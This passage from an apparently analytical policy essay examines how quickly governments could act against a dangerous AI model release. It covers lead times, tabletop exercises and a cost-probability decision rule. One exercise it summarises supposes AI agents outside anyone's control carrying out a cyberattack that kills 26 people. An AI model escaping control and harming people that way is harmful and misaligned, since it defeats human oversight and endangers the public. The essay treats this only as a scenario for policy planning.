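With 31 days of warning, the response from the first example would be 11 days late. Even with 100 days, an American order would not bind a company that trained its model abroad on chips it already had. The last American decision that could have stopped the model was probably about a chip sale or a cloud-computing contract a year or more earlier, when nobody knew what the chips would produce. After the upload, the government could tell American websites to take their copies down, but copies elsewhere would stay up.

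*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced this problem. Fifteen to twenty senior officials at each session played cabinet ministers. In the first half, criminals were exploiting a model whose developer had the government's backing, so ministers had some influence over the company. In the second half, a competing open-weight model with equivalent abilities and few safeguards appeared, and their influence over the first company no longer helped. The players wanted international cooperation but found negotiations too slow for a crisis.

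Governments can still prepare defenses, and the timing test applies to that too. In this case, the first sign is an American closed model with the same skill, and the last useful moment is the day an open-weight equivalent appears. A cautious estimate of the lag between the two is four months, or about 120 days.

| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test what the American model can attack | 21 | Sourced, roughly, from reviews in 2026 |
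| Find out which important systems are exposed | 45 | Assumed |
| Fix or isolate the most important ones | 60 | Assumed |
| Total | 126 | |

If the lag was four months, the defenders would be six days short. If it was six months, they would have 54 days to spare. A government that had surveyed its systems in advance would need only 81 days, leaving 39 to spare even with the four-month lag. In the European exercises, national agencies had no such survey and could not decide which systems to protect first. The survey does not depend on any particular model, so officials could start it today.

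These figures are for hacking. Defenses against a biological weapon would take far longer. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants. Players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build.

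If the foreign developer reached a skill first, the time available to intervene would start only when officials learned about the model, perhaps on the day it was uploaded.

### When to act on an uncertain warning

The examples so far assume that officials want to act. Usually they will have a warning that might be wrong, and they must decide whether it is good enough. A simpler version of the rule for acting before a hearing counts the cost of acting whether or not the danger is real. Officials should act if:

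*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* is the loss that acting would avoid, and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose, with invented figures, that holding back a model costs $1 billion and would avoid a loss of $50 billion. The expected loss, *p* × *L*, equals the cost when *p* is 1 ÷ 50, so officials should act on any probability above 2%.

Only avoidable losses count. If an equivalent open-weight model will appear in four months and cause most of the same damage, holding back the closed model may prevent only $5 billion of the damage, and the threshold rises to 20%.

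It is also easy to underestimate the downsides of intervening by counting only lost sales. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that after the June 2026 order, leaders of AI companies disliked the prospect of losing time in a global race, and European officials and other US allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington.

The rule helps officials decide how long to wait for more evidence. In the earlier example, one warning signal raised the probability that a model was dangerous from 2% to about 16%, and a second raised it to 62%. With a 2% threshold, the first signal is enough to justify acting. If officials wait 35 days for the second and it never comes, the probability falls back to 2%, which is no clear reason not to act. Waiting would therefore delay action by five weeks and hardly ever change the decision. If acting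 cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 20%, and waiting for the second signal would make sense if there was time.

**Irreversible harm.** Officials can lift an order but cannot recall published weights, which favors a short, cheap delay over either the full restriction or no action. The rule does not account for this because it covers only a single decision. If a three-week hold while testers finish costs $100 million, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.2%, a tenth of the threshold for the full restriction. Officials could then decide about the full restriction with better evidence.

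The rule stops being useful when the possible losses are very large. If the avoidable loss were $50 trillion, the threshold for the full restriction would be a probability of 0.002%. Nobody can tell a 0.002% risk from a 0.0002% risk, so the rule would justify stopping almost any model for which someone could describe a frightening scenario. For losses that large, officials need a further test, such as evidence that the model has the skill in question.

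**Repeated false alarms.** An office that always acted at exactly 2% would be wrong 49 times out of 50. Its 50 interventions would cost $50 billion and avoid one loss of the same size, so it would break even if false alarms had no other effects. But after each false alarm, developers would share less and ministers would take the next warning less seriously, as Israel's leaders may have done in 1973. If each false alarm did $500 million of such damage, the threshold would rise to about 3%. The rise is only about one percentage point because the loss is so large compared with the cost of intervening. The damage would be much greater if developers stopped giving notice altogether.

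**Unreliable probabilities.** There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate *p*, but the rule still works when officials are uncertain. If the probability is equally likely to be 0.2% or 10%, the average is 5.1% and officials should act. Bias is a bigger problem, because an agency that wants more power may put the figure too high and a developer with a launch date may put it too low. Officials can check an estimate by asking how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. An estimate of 20% would have to be ten times too high, so they can act without arguing about the exact number. At 3%, a modest error would reverse the decision, so a temporary hold that does little harm is probably better than a confident decision either way.

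### Testing the estimate in exercises

The three-day estimate for a decision is the least well-supported number in the first example, because there are so few real decisions to compare it with. Governments can get better evidence by practicing these decisions.

The largest published set of AI crisis exercises is the "Day After" games from RAND, a US research organization. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, though players often disagreed about the definition.

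*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour game in which 10 to 16 people, many of them current or former officials, play members of the National Security Council. In the first half, they learn that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. They have to advise the president in both halves.

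A two-hour game in which a week passes between turns can show which questions would take up time in a real decision, but not how long the decision would take. In all four runs, the players' advice depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, and if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, so the decision had to wait for the investigation. Some players looked for "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that the attackers might control. Taking these measures during the investigation, like drafting an order during a review, shortens the overall response.

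The European players lost time earlier in the process. They had not agreed in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, and they debated what they were facing instead of responding to it. An estimate that counts only from when officials begin to assess the model would omit this debate. If the debate took five days, the 31-day total in the first example would become 36.

In a third set of games, the players disagreed about how much time they had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which China launched a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then announced that it had reached AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would short-circuit the government's normal procedures. Governments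 should therefore put an estimate of the available time, and the reasons for it, in the plan before a crisis. Otherwise, officials may choose a figure that suits the response they already prefer.

Some decisions will have to be made faster than officials can meet. A US Army exercise in May 2026, which involved executives from 14 technology companies, was set in a 2027 cyberwar in which AI-driven attacks adapted arguably faster than human defenders could. Afterward, Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, asked whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation (Breaking Defense, 2026). Leaders who want to delegate such decisions have to set the limits beforehand.

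To test a timing estimate, a government would need a more demanding exercise than these. It could send a mock notice without telling staff the date in advance, and run the exercise for the full 30 days. The people who would handle a real notice would take part, including the lawyers, who would have to produce an order that a court might accept. Someone would play a developer that disputes the evidence, and at least one minister would be away. An observer would record when each step started and finished.

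Suppose three such drills found that the decision took four, six and 11 days. The most likely value should rise from three days to about six, which puts the total back at 34 days, and the longest value should be more than ten days. Real decisions might still be slower, because no one risks losing money or an election in a drill. They might also be faster if the danger was obvious. Three drills are a small sample, but they are better evidence than a guess, and they would also give the staff some practice.

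### Building capacity before the warning comes

The survey, the reserved testers, the drafted order and the drills all have to exist before anyone knows which model will need them. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue more generally that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet regulating it heavily. They reject leaving the matter to the market because companies under competitive pressure may spend too little on safety and would bear only part of the damage from a national security disaster. They also reject strict rules now because the uncertainty that makes people want rules also makes it hard to know what the rules should cover.

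Their argument depends mostly on lead times. If institutions take years to build and AI can change within months, a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will start too late. The second example supports this, since a reporting system that does not exist on day 0 cannot help by day 60. So does the time it can take to recruit and clear a single evaluator. The argument is weaker if AI progresses slowly or governments can borrow experts quickly, but neither seems safe to assume now.

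They want governments to have the power to collect information, protected channels for whistleblowers, ways to share information with allies, definitions that officials can update without a new law, and the capacity to test models before release. They say the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would pay the cost.

The cost to taxpayers looks small. The Institute for Progress priced a well-equipped CAISI at $84 million a year. If the loss at stake is $50 billion, that spending pays for itself if it cuts the annual chance of the loss by about 0.17 percentage points, or one in 600. Whether it would do so is a guess, but the required reduction is small. Winter and Bullock go further, saying that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even slightly would be worth the cost. That claim is too strong to be much help, because it would justify every program and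 give no reason to choose the evaluators over the survey.

The claim about companies is harder to accept in full, because the proposals include the option of mandatory testing, and waiting 49 days for a review is a real loss for a company. Reporting rules and whistleblower channels burden companies much less. A government could start with those and keep mandatory testing in reserve, which seems to be what the proposal intends.

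The more serious objection is that a government could misuse these powers. Chan and colleagues, who also want governments to prepare early, warn that poorly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except one it favors. Definitions that officials can change quickly are useful when the technology changes, but they are also easier to use against a particular company. A future administration would inherit these powers, whatever the intentions of the one that created them.

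This risk comes mainly from the power to stop a model, and much less from the ability to understand one. Evaluators, surveys and drills give officials little to abuse, although confidential reports could leak or help a favored competitor. A government can therefore build that capacity first, and require written findings and a judge's review for any new power to give orders. Low capacity is not a safeguard, since it did not stop the government from restricting Anthropic's models in June 2026. A well-staffed testing body would have made a weak case easier to recognize, but only if it was free to publish its results.
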